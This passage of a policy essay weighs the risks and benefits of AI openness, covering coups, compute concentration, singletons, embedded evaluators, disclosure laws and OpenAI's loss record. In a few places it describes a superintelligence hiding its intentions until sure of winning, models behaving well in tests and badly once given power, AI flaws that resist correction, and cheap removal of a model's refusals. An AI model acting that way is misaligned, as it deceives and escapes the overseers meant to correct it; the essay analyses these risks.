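Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America. She also spoke of treating the technology as a public good. In economics, a public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others, such as street lighting. Published weights come close, since no owner can take them back. Seger does have reservations about openness, including doubts about the comparison with open-source software.

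People who seize a country normally need soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. *AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing a longer report, rates the risk of such coups as comparable in importance to AI itself taking over, and much more neglected. The report focuses on takeovers of a single country, but the post suggests that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world.

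Wide access to AI would help prevent a takeover, because a legislature or an opposition party could use its own AI to investigate and resist. They could pay for a closed model, but the company could cut them off, perhaps on the plotters' orders. Open weights can't be recalled once they are released. That makes them dangerous in a criminal's hands, but it also means that a would-be dictator's opponents could keep using them.

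The same weights might also help the plotters. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that hacking abilities like those of Mythos will eventually reach open models. A small group could then disable important digital infrastructure at a critical moment, with less skill and fewer people than it would need today. Openness therefore protects better against a president or chief executive who already has the best AI than against a faction that has none.

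Openness is also weaker protection than Musk's statement suggests, because a developer planning to seize power would not publish its best model. Everyone else would have only the models that other developers had released, which might be several months old. Those models could be enough to resist a slow accumulation of power, but they would be of little use if AI were improving so quickly that a few months' lead was decisive.

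### Who gains if chips are the bottleneck?

When a model's code and weights are free, influence depends mainly on who owns the hardware to run it. Someone with one rented server might run a few copies, while a company with a million chips could run enough to staff a government.

Bostrom expected greater openness to make hardware more likely to determine who controls AI, and he saw some advantages in this. Computing power was fairly widely distributed across countries, people could buy it with ordinary wealth, and governments could control it to some extent. But any one laboratory might make a breakthrough in algorithms. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to make a decisive discovery than to acquire most of the world's computing power. Someone who would rather see existing governments, elites and ordinary people control AI, roughly in proportion to the power they already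 have, might therefore want hardware to be the deciding factor.

That is a much less democratic hope than Musk's, and computing power now looks less evenly spread than it did in 2017. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, writes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and that universities have almost no access to computing on the necessary scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing oligopoly of five companies, in which better models attract more users, whose data then improves the models. Five is now too low, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are only months behind, though they also need a great many chips.

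In August 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing power it requires. He argued that open models only partly solve this, since people still need computing power to train and run them (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Amodei's company competes with open models, but his opponents seem to accept his point about hardware. The letter Nvidia published in July includes a request that policymakers expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, which would hardly be necessary if open weights were enough.

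Nvidia's position complicates the argument that openness disperses power. Artzi notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that the company has an interest in having customers too small to design their own chips. The market for models could become very competitive while everyone in it depended on one chip supplier.

Power may also concentrate in the software built around a model. In Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's technology chief argues that what matters is who controls this software and whether customers can leave it. According to the article, open models account for about a third of use but only 4% of the value captured. A company could therefore dominate the market with a product built on a model that anyone can download.

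Open weights can still help against monopoly. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let people in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI, and give more people a real say in how it is tested and governed. This is plausible for a university or a medium-sized country that can afford some chips but could never train a frontier model. Such users gain independence from the developer but remain less powerful than it is.

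### When only a few ideas are missing

Openness could instead help a very small group win if computing power is already plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing. In this situation, which Bostrom calls a hardware overhang, whoever finds the algorithm can use it at once.

He illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher has a chance of finding each idea at a rate r per year. The probability that a lone researcher finds a particular idea within y years is

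p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of n researchers who share everything finds it with probability

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

Each side needs all k ideas, so the group's chance of success is qᵏ and the other side's is pᵏ, which makes the group (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed.

Take a 1% yearly rate for each idea, a period of ten years, and a group of 100.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of 100 succeeds | Group's advantage |
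|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | About 10 times |
| 2 | 0.91% | Over 99.9% | About 110 times |
| 3 | 0.086% | Over 99.9% | About 1,160 times |

When developers keep everything secret, each has to find all three ideas alone, which gives large groups an enormous advantage. If developers publish the first two, only the third is left to find, and a lone researcher has a realistic chance of finding it.

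The table gives the chance of succeeding within ten years, not the chance of finishing first. Suppose the group of 100 is racing against 100 people who each work alone. With three ideas missing and no sharing between rivals, someone working alone finishes first only about 0.15% of the time. If two of those ideas are published, someone working alone finishes first half the time, because both sides have the same number of people looking for the one remaining idea.

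Sharing almost everything could let a lone developer gain the monopoly that Musk wanted to prevent. Whether that is good depends on who the developer is. "A guy in a garage", as Bostrom puts it, answers to nobody, while large groups are more likely to answer to a government or to shareholders.

Frontier AI in 2026 does not look much like this, because a lone researcher with a brilliant idea would still need a great many chips to test it and train a model. Ideas can replace some of the chips, as Moonshot showed when it matched Grok 4's general ability with a small fraction of the compute, but Moonshot is a well-funded company. AI systems also do a growing share of research, so the size of a research group increasingly depends on how many chips it has. If the group of 100 also ran 9,900 AI researchers as good as its human ones, it would beat the 100 loners to the last idea 99% of the time.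 Chips therefore seem a more likely bottleneck than ideas, and if so, openness mostly favours large companies and states over lone researchers.

### A monopoly is not the same as a singleton

Bostrom distinguishes between a small group capturing the future and the formation of a singleton, both of which openness makes less likely. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to solve global coordination problems such as arms races. People could live in freedom or under tyranny with or without a singleton.

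| | Many people shape decisions | A few people shape decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One agency at the top | A democratic world federation | A global dictatorship |
| Many independent powers | Rival democracies | Rival dictatorships |

Someone can oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. Bostrom wants one mainly because attack might be much cheaper than defence. He imagines that advanced biotechnology lets people cheaply engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment, while protection against it remains unaffordable. In a world of many powers, somebody would eventually release it through war, blackmail, madness or an accident.

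The risk grows with the number of powers. If each has a 0.1% chance of releasing the microbe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1% with ten powers and 63% with a thousand. The same thing could happen with cyberweapons, drones, or a technology nobody has thought of yet, and the world would have to avoid disaster with every one.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* raises the same concern. It argues that defences for infrastructure may keep up with new weapons, but human bodies are a roughly fixed target. It treats states as a greater concern than terrorists, and gives the example that North Korea might become able to kill billions of people. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that openly spreading ever more capable systems could make the world unstable and impossible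 to control. But he said he wanted developers to open-source every model that did not carry such risks.

Bostrom's second worry about a world of many powers concerns digital minds. If software can do a worker's job, its owner has a reason to keep making copies until another one would earn no more than it costs to run. The copies might have to work as hard as possible merely to pay for their electricity. If they can suffer, this could be an enormous moral disaster. A country that passed laws to protect them would probably just drive the business abroad, because software can move much more easily than people.

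Critics of concentrated power think a singleton would be worse. Konwinski argues that democracy and open science both rest on scepticism about concentrated authority, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". Artzi suggests that having many models may keep the world from settling into a single way of thinking. People under bad governments have sometimes been able to flee, get help from abroad, or point to a neighbour that did better. A singleton would remove these options, and if it used superintelligence to watch its subjects, it might never fall. Kantrowitz's worry about cherished errors also applies, since a singleton would have no outside critics to point out its mistakes.

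These objections are strongest against a global dictatorship, and Bostrom could reply that he had a better singleton in mind. But nobody knows how to keep an unchallengeable authority accountable, and the first group to build superintelligence may not be trying to found a democratic federation. Critics of a singleton, however, still need an answer to the microbe example. The most promising answer is probably a set of narrow agreements that strictly control a few technologies but leave states independent. Widespread open release would make even these agreements harder to reach, because more actors would have to join.

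### Is monopoly the lesser danger?

In his 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argued that even a monopoly would be tolerable compared with extinction. People once feared that Microsoft would use Windows to dominate everything, but Apple and Google overtook it. If an AI company became too powerful, the government could break it up. If it somehow took over the world anyway, Alexander thought Larry Page of Google might be no worse than many existing rulers. He noted that the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly did not exploit its position. When an interviewer asked Musk and Altman what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their work, Alexander thought they had missed the real difficulty, because he did not expect anyone to be able to control the first superintelligence at all.

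The ranking is reasonable if the choice really is between extinction and rule by Larry Page. But Alexander relied on governments to restrain companies, which doesn't help if the government itself is seizing power. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because the American monopoly lasted only four years and running even a conquered country would still have required many people's cooperation, which AI might make unnecessary.

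Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, reject the trade-off between preventing tyranny and preventing extinction. They argue that open-sourcing even artificial general intelligence would make an existential catastrophe less likely, by helping researchers align AI and by maintaining a balance of power, though they acknowledge that discussion of such systems is highly speculative. Their argument depends heavily on whether a balance of power among AIs would keep people safe.

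### Would many AIs check one another?

Altman thought openness would prevent this. In the 2015 interview, he said that most people are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried far more about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

Bostrom calls this line of thinking "quite problematic", partly because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will protect humans. Our ancestors competed fiercely with one another, but this did little to protect the other human-like species alive at the time. AIs that keep one another in check might still divide the world among themselves.

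The AIs may also fail together. Suppose there are five systems, each with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would eventually turn it against people. The chance that all five have such a flaw is one in 100,000 if the flaws are independent, but 10% if the systems are copies of one design. Openness increases the number of developers but also encourages them to build on the same code and weights, so Bostrom could not tell whether it would make the world's AIs more diverse. Distillation may also make models more alike.

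Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one system is flawed. If each design has an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one of five is flawed is 41%. Diversity is an improvement only if the sound systems can contain the flawed one. They probably could contain a hacker's chatbot, but they might not contain a system that could make the microbe in Bostrom's example, where one failure is enough to cause disaster.

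AIs can also cause harm that none of them intended. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, simple trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed for a few minutes. More sophisticated systems could interact in ways that are harder to foresee, or cooperate in ways that people can't follow.

In a more attractive version of Altman's picture, AIs with different goals compete for human customers and investors, much as companies do. Different developers would naturally give their AIs different goals, whereas a single developer would have little reason to build a rival to itself. But companies compete by offering good deals largely because a state stops them from robbing their customers. If nothing were strong enough to police the AIs, Bostrom suggests, their competition would be more like that of seventeenth-century Europe. The AIs would be the great powers, and human populations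 would be small principalities hoping they had allied themselves with the winning side.

Altman's hope therefore depends on some authority that can enforce rules on every AI, which is close to what a singleton would provide. At AI's current level, governments can enforce those rules, and having many models monitor one another has some value. But such monitoring is a poor reason to expect safety once AI is more capable than governments.

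### Alexander's view in 2026

Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, but in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) he says he is now neutral about open weights. He explains that in OpenAI's early days, he and other critics did not know how much computing power AI would need. They imagined that the algorithms could leak and that anyone who had them could become a frontier laboratory. It turned out that people can use an open model but can't improve on it.

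He also finds Musk's argument more attractive than he used to. Open weights are the only kind of AI that a user can truly own, and if AI becomes central to everything, he thinks they could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He believes people could avoid serfdom without open weights, but that they would have fewer and harder ways to do it.

He notes that nobody can yet align AI reliably, so the danger of AI taking over comes from careful companies' models as well as hobbyists'. If the companies did solve alignment, he expects their models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, which would leave time to prepare a defence.

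Alexander worries more about criminals, but he thinks campaigners should save their influence for threats that give no warning, because the public hates preparing for disasters and readily overreacts once one has begun. He argues that a superintelligence planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, so waiting for evidence would be fatal, whereas attacks by hackers and terrorists would reveal the danger early. He expects AI to make a biological attack twice as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first few deaths. He concedes that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

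Under this plan, a ban would stop only the next release, so it would come too late if the model behind the first small attack could also support a much larger one. Alexander's claim that users can't improve open models is also truer of individuals than of companies, because a company with enough chips can keep training published weights. Still, he is right that the need for computing power removes much of what made openness alarming in 2015. That need also weakens the case for openness, because people who can't improve their models will depend on someone else for better ones.

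### Why the two moral views can disagree

Bostrom judged that the political effects of a closer race would probably increase existential risk. He found it attractive that a closer race would make capture by a small group less likely, but it would also make a singleton less likely, which might be catastrophic. In a footnote he added that a close race looks more desirable on a person-affecting view, which gives priority to people alive now.

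His reason is that extra wealth matters less the more someone already has. A civilisation with superintelligence might be so rich that even a tiny share of its wealth would give a person nearly everything they could want. For someone alive today, getting some share therefore matters far more than getting a big one, and the worst outcome short of death is to get nothing. A close race makes it more likely that many people get something.

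As an example with invented numbers, suppose more openness raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 15% but, if humanity survives, also raises the chance that people share widely in the benefits from 50% to 90%. If a widely shared future has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0, whether more openness is better depends on the value of a future that a few people control.

| How someone values a future that a few people control | Less openness | More openness |
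|---|---|---|
| 20, because people alive now are left out | 57 | 78 |
| 95, because it still contains vast numbers of good lives | 93 | 85 |
| 50, because the rulers waste half of what was possible | 71 | 81 |

The first row represents a person-affecting view, which strongly favours openness. Someone with these values would accept an extinction risk of up to 38% before preferring less openness. The other two rows represent impersonal views, which give future people equal weight. In the second row, losing the future is much worse than sharing it unfairly, so the extra ten percentage points of extinction risk outweigh the benefits of openness. But an impersonal view can also favour openness. In this example it does so whenever a future controlled by a few is worth less than about 74, and a cruel regime that lasted for millions of years could be worth far less than that.

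People who agree about the facts can still disagree about openness, partly because they differ on how bad permanent rule by a few would be. It also matters whether openness is the only way to give people a share of the benefits. If developers could make a binding promise to distribute them, someone who cared only about people alive now would have much less reason to accept the closer race that openness brings.

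## Which kinds of openness stay valuable near transformative AI?

Sharing code, methods or weights narrows the gaps between developers because the recipients can build with them. A developer can also publish how it keeps its systems under control, let outsiders inspect them, disclose how capable they are, or explain who will govern them. Bostrom was more favourable to most of these other kinds of openness, since they don't have to help a rival build anything.

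### Safety methods

Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. A catastrophe at one developer would harm the others too, so a laboratory gains when its competitors' systems become safer. It usually loses little by sharing its safety methods, because a method for controlling AI does not by itself make anyone's AI more powerful.

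The data filtering that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested is a good example of research that stays valuable to share. It kept dangerous biology out of the models without affecting unrelated skills, so a rival that copied it would get a model less useful to someone making a weapon and no better at anything else.

Other methods improve safety and capability together. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Suppose a laboratory builds an automatic grader that spots subtle false statements in long answers, and uses it to reward honesty. A rival could use the same grader to reward correct proofs and working programs, and might gain more in capability than in safety.

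This kind of spillover does not always justify secrecy, because companies readily adopt a safety method that also improves their products but may ignore one that only slows them down. A laboratory still has to estimate both the spillover and the gain in adoption before it publishes.

A lab may also want to explain how a safety test works but keep the questions private, because they could otherwise end up in the next model's training data, and the model might then recognise the test. Sharing control methods could also make the political problem worse, since they work equally well for a dictator.

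### Why developers need outsiders

Keeping a system secret prevents outside experts from making it safer or more powerful. Bostrom saw reason to expect outside access to help safety more, since developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about performance.

Developers get plenty of objective feedback about performance, because a model that is bad at programming writes programs that don't run. Feedback about safety is scarcer, because a model might behave well in every test and badly once it had real power, and nobody can safely give it that power to find out. An optimistic developer can therefore stay wrong about safety for a long time. Bostrom compared this with the dispute over experiments on dangerous flu viruses, where epidemiologists from a neighbouring field debated the risks with the flu researchers most directly involved.

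Bostrom also expected outsiders to put a larger share of their effort into safety than developers' own staff, who have stronger selfish reasons to work on performance. However, outsiders may prefer performance work because it is more fun or shows off their skills. An unusually conscientious laboratory might also find that outsiders cared less about safety than its own staff did, though he warned that most laboratories will think themselves unusually conscientious whether or not they are.

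Open weights allow the most independent scrutiny, because nobody needs the developer's permission. Tse and colleagues report that people who fine-tune a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safeguards by accident. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own records could therefore make it less safe, and the developer's original safety tests might not apply to the hospital's version. Outsiders have also learned that they can remove GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply and that some of its success at finding software flaws came from memorised code. Some research into a model's internal calculations requires the weights, because a developer's service does not usually show those calculations.

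Outsiders can't learn how a company makes decisions from a model's weights. The most capable models are also closed, and research on open models helps with closed ones only if the two are similar enough.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since October 2026, leading closed developers have given outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and some of the evidence.

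The evaluators include SecureBio, Accenture and METR. Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and workspace and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require it to redact sensitive information. METR may disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

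METR used this right in its November assessment of research at Anthropic, which Anthropic had heavily redacted. It published its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it. Readers cannot check METR's interpretation and have to rely on its authority, contrary to Merton's norm of universalism.

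OpenAI announced similar agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank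 cannot dismiss its supervisor.

Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the new access, so the criticism is about the arrangement's design, not its results. METR's openness about the redactions suggests it has some independence. The problem of revocable access is harder to solve without a law. In December, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed embedded evaluators with employee-like access among the principles Amodei now proposes for AI legislation.

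### The case against training advanced AI in secret

Openness about capabilities helps people prepare, but it also lets rivals see where they stand. Bostrom thought its effects were mixed: better forecasts could lead to more work on controlling AI when the danger was real and help governments see when to intervene, but he noted that such information makes the race more dangerous in the Armstrong model. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this effect depends on how decisive small advantages are.

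Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues for disclosure in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months while using it to build something more powerful. He guessed that companies already waited three to nine months between developing a new capability and announcing it. Fear of competitors, public anger and government intervention would give them reasons to wait longer.

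A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably make a catastrophic mistake. Some flaws lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them, and in a sufficiently powerful system, one such flaw could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the AI turned out to be safe, the same small group would have unprecedented power.

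Kokotajlo used to believe openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He now thinks rivals will be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", and that China's government will find out what American laboratories are doing even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also hoped well-meaning people would reach AGI first, but now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

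He still does not want terrorists to have the weights. His compromise has several parts:

- Once its AI passes agreed scores, a company publishes the best results of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally.
- The company publishes its argument that its AI is safe, and employees may criticise it without approval.

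Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the AI, but he is less confident in these policies than in his general argument. One reader replied that whoever sets a superintelligence's goals will hold all the power, even if the public is watching. That is a good reason not to rely on publicity alone, but secrecy would make it even harder for anyone to object.

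The companies have so far been less secretive than he feared. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that they have stronger unreleased models, though they keep many details private.

### When a warning speeds up a rival

Kokotajlo's argument relies on rivals already going about as fast as they can. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what happens if they can still speed up. Ding starts from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, in which the company warned that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning alerted defenders that they had to act, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had built such a model.

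In the model, a laboratory has proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning that proves the danger without revealing how advanced its research is. Defenders respond to a warning by making an accident less likely. A rival then decides whether to make its next investment sooner, which would make an accident more likely. An accident would hurt both the laboratory and the rival.

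Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a laboratory that issues a warning gives its rival some evidence that it is ahead. The model is based on the assumptions that the rival could still catch up and that a laboratory loses more from being chased if it really is ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with proof of danger are advanced. A rival gives up 6 to speed up after a warning and gets 10 in return only if the laboratory is advanced. The rival therefore benefits only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60%. If every laboratory with proof had to publish it, that chance would be 70%, and the rival would always speed up.

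When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose, so a warning is weaker evidence of a lead. If the rival always sped up, so many advanced laboratories could stay silent that the chance of a lead after a warning would be only 44% (with the reward of 3.25 in the table below), and the rival would no longer benefit from speeding up. The rival therefore speeds up only some of the time, just often enough to keep that chance at 60%.

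The table shows how this changes with the outside reward for warning, such as a subsidy or good publicity, measured in the same units as the rival's costs. In the example, speeding up raises the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points, and a public warning lets defenders lower it by 3. The values in the last column are much smaller because they are averages over all projects, most of which never produce a warning.

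| Outside reward | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel as well | 31% | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

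If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to avoid the shared accident, its warnings reduce the risk on average, because warning is a burden it would otherwise avoid. With no reward, however, the model also has an equilibrium in which nobody warns. A moderate reward leads laboratories to share useful warnings they would have withheld. A large reward leads them to chase it so much that warnings make an accident more likely.

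OpenAI's chief executive called the Mythos announcement "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic had an outside reward for its warning, so the model's guarantee that the warning made people safer no longer holds.

The confidential channel helps a great deal, even though it reaches fewer defenders in the example. Because some advanced laboratories use it instead of warning publicly, the rival has less reason to chase laboratories that warn publicly, and more laboratories of both kinds report.

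Ding could not tell from public records whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. So rivals do respond to news of progress, which is some evidence against Kokotajlo's view that disclosure makes little difference to them. However, moving people to a different problem does not necessarily speed up a company's research overall.

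The model fits software flaws better than superintelligence. Defenders can patch a browser, but they could do little if a laboratory warned that it might be losing control of its AI. Such a warning would help mainly if it led governments or other laboratories to slow down, but the model does not include governments. Confidential reporting also does nothing about Kokotajlo's worry that a small group would make all the decisions. A laboratory could partly address both concerns by giving the details to defenders and independent evaluators first and telling the public about the danger soon afterwards.

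### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed how fast its pretraining had been improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) reported the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of their training. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

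The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Assuming Pachocki used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% on geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%.

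*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analysed the record for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but less than six months at the new one. Nobody knows whether the new trend will last, but a government deciding how urgently to prepare would want to know about it.

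The philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test data.

Competitors also learned from the record. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as evidence that pretraining still brings improvements, and a rival deciding whether to pay for a larger training run could draw the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase inferred that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. But the loss figures do not show how OpenAI achieved these improvements.

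Kaplan released Anthropic's loss figures twelve days after OpenAI's post and described the release as "responding in kind". One company's openness clearly encouraged another's. It might also have encouraged rivals to speed up, but that would be hard to detect from outside, especially so soon.

The two companies' figures are not comparable because each company tests on its own code and they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8.

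In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could easily create a shared test, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, and its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Subtler tricks would be harder to notice, so auditors would need to inspect the training data and code.

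Kaplan's figures also illustrate his point that loss doesn't reflect later training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, so anyone who followed only the loss would have missed the improvement.

A loss record is still a good example of what to disclose near transformative AI, because it shows much more about how fast AI is progressing than about how to make that progress. The public would also need other measures, and independent evaluators to check them.

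### Goals, governance and enmity

Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. He expected it to help projects whose goals many people could support. It might also build trust, so that developers felt less pressure to sacrifice safety to win. In the race models, this would mean lower enmity.

One of his suggestions is that developers own shares in one another. Suppose two companies are racing for a prize and each owns 20% of the other. The winner keeps 80% of the prize and the loser gets 20%, a quarter as much, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.75. In the Armstrong model with two teams, μ = 2 and public capabilities, this lowers the risk of disaster from 42% to 33%.

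Rivals can rely on shareholdings because a company cannot quietly cancel them. A mission statement is much less credible, since the board may be able to rewrite it. Openness about governance helps rivals judge such promises by showing who could break them, for instance a chief executive who can overrule the safety team. Bostrom also suggested that a neutral third party could monitor progress at each organisation and help settle disputes.

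Openness about goals can also increase hostility. If a company revealed that it planned to dominate its competitors, they would have more reason to race. The public would still be entitled to know, and a government might be able to intervene.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

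SB 53 requires a public report with each new frontier model and protects employees who report serious dangers. It also makes a developer's published promises more credible, because violating its own framework is illegal. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large developer.

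Neither law requires anyone to publish weights, source code or training methods, so the laws should do little to narrow the gap between competing developers. They also don't require developers to tell the public everything Kokotajlo wants it to know. Under SB 53, developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state's emergency services office, not to the public. A company could therefore comply while secretly using an AI far more capable than any it had announced. Some officials might know about the danger, but outside researchers would have no right to examine the model.

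The table compares these kinds of openness with openness about findings, code, weights and data. Bostrom thought sharing data was much like sharing science and code, but with the added problem of users' privacy.

| What developers share | Near-term value | Value near transformative AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | High | High, unless the method also adds much capability | Whether rivals will adopt methods that slow them down |
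| Access for outside scrutiny | High | High, if inspectors protect sensitive details | Whether evaluators can stay independent and keep their access |
| Capabilities and forecasts | High | Probably high for the pace of progress and known dangers | Whether rivals can still speed up in response |
| Goals and governance | Moderate | High, if the commitments are credible | Who can enforce the commitments |
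| Scientific findings and code | High | Probably negative in a close race | Whether rivals mainly lack ideas or chips |
| Model weights | High for most models | Probably negative for the most capable models | Whether wider access prevents more abuse of power than it enables |
| Training data | Moderate, where privacy allows | Similar to code if the data help build frontier models | Which data rivals lack |

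## Can a developer start open and close later?

Publishing code, methods and weights does the most good and the least harm while superintelligence is far away. This suggests that a developer could share freely for now and stop before the final stage. Bostrom saw a good argument for this plan. If the final stage is many years off, whatever a developer publishes today would have spread by then anyway, so publishing early brings the benefits forward without making the race any tighter at the end.

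In 2017, Google published the design behind today's language models. If it had kept the design secret, somebody else would probably have found something similar within a few years. By contrast, a method that a laboratory discovers three months before superintelligence might not spread before then unless the laboratory publishes it.

Bostrom also gave the main objection. Many people favour openness because they hope it will stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. But a developer that is free to close at any time can close just when it has something worth monopolising. Its rivals know this, so its openness today gives them little reason to expect a share of the benefits later.

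Openness might be hard to reverse. Bostrom thought that researchers could come to treat it as a norm, or that a developer could make commitments it could not easily escape. The harder it was for the developer to stop sharing, the more believable its promise to share would be, and rivals who expected to benefit even if they lost would have less reason to cut corners. But the developer would also have to keep sharing its methods when the race was close.

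### What OpenAI planned

OpenAI is the best-documented case. In its December 2015 founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code. It also said it would share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions, but it did not say when this openness might end.

Three weeks later the research director, Ilya Sutskever, emailed Elon Musk and two other founders about Scott Alexander's essay against open AI. In the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Sutskever argued that if AI took off quickly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build unsafe AI. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI drew nearer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it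 existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

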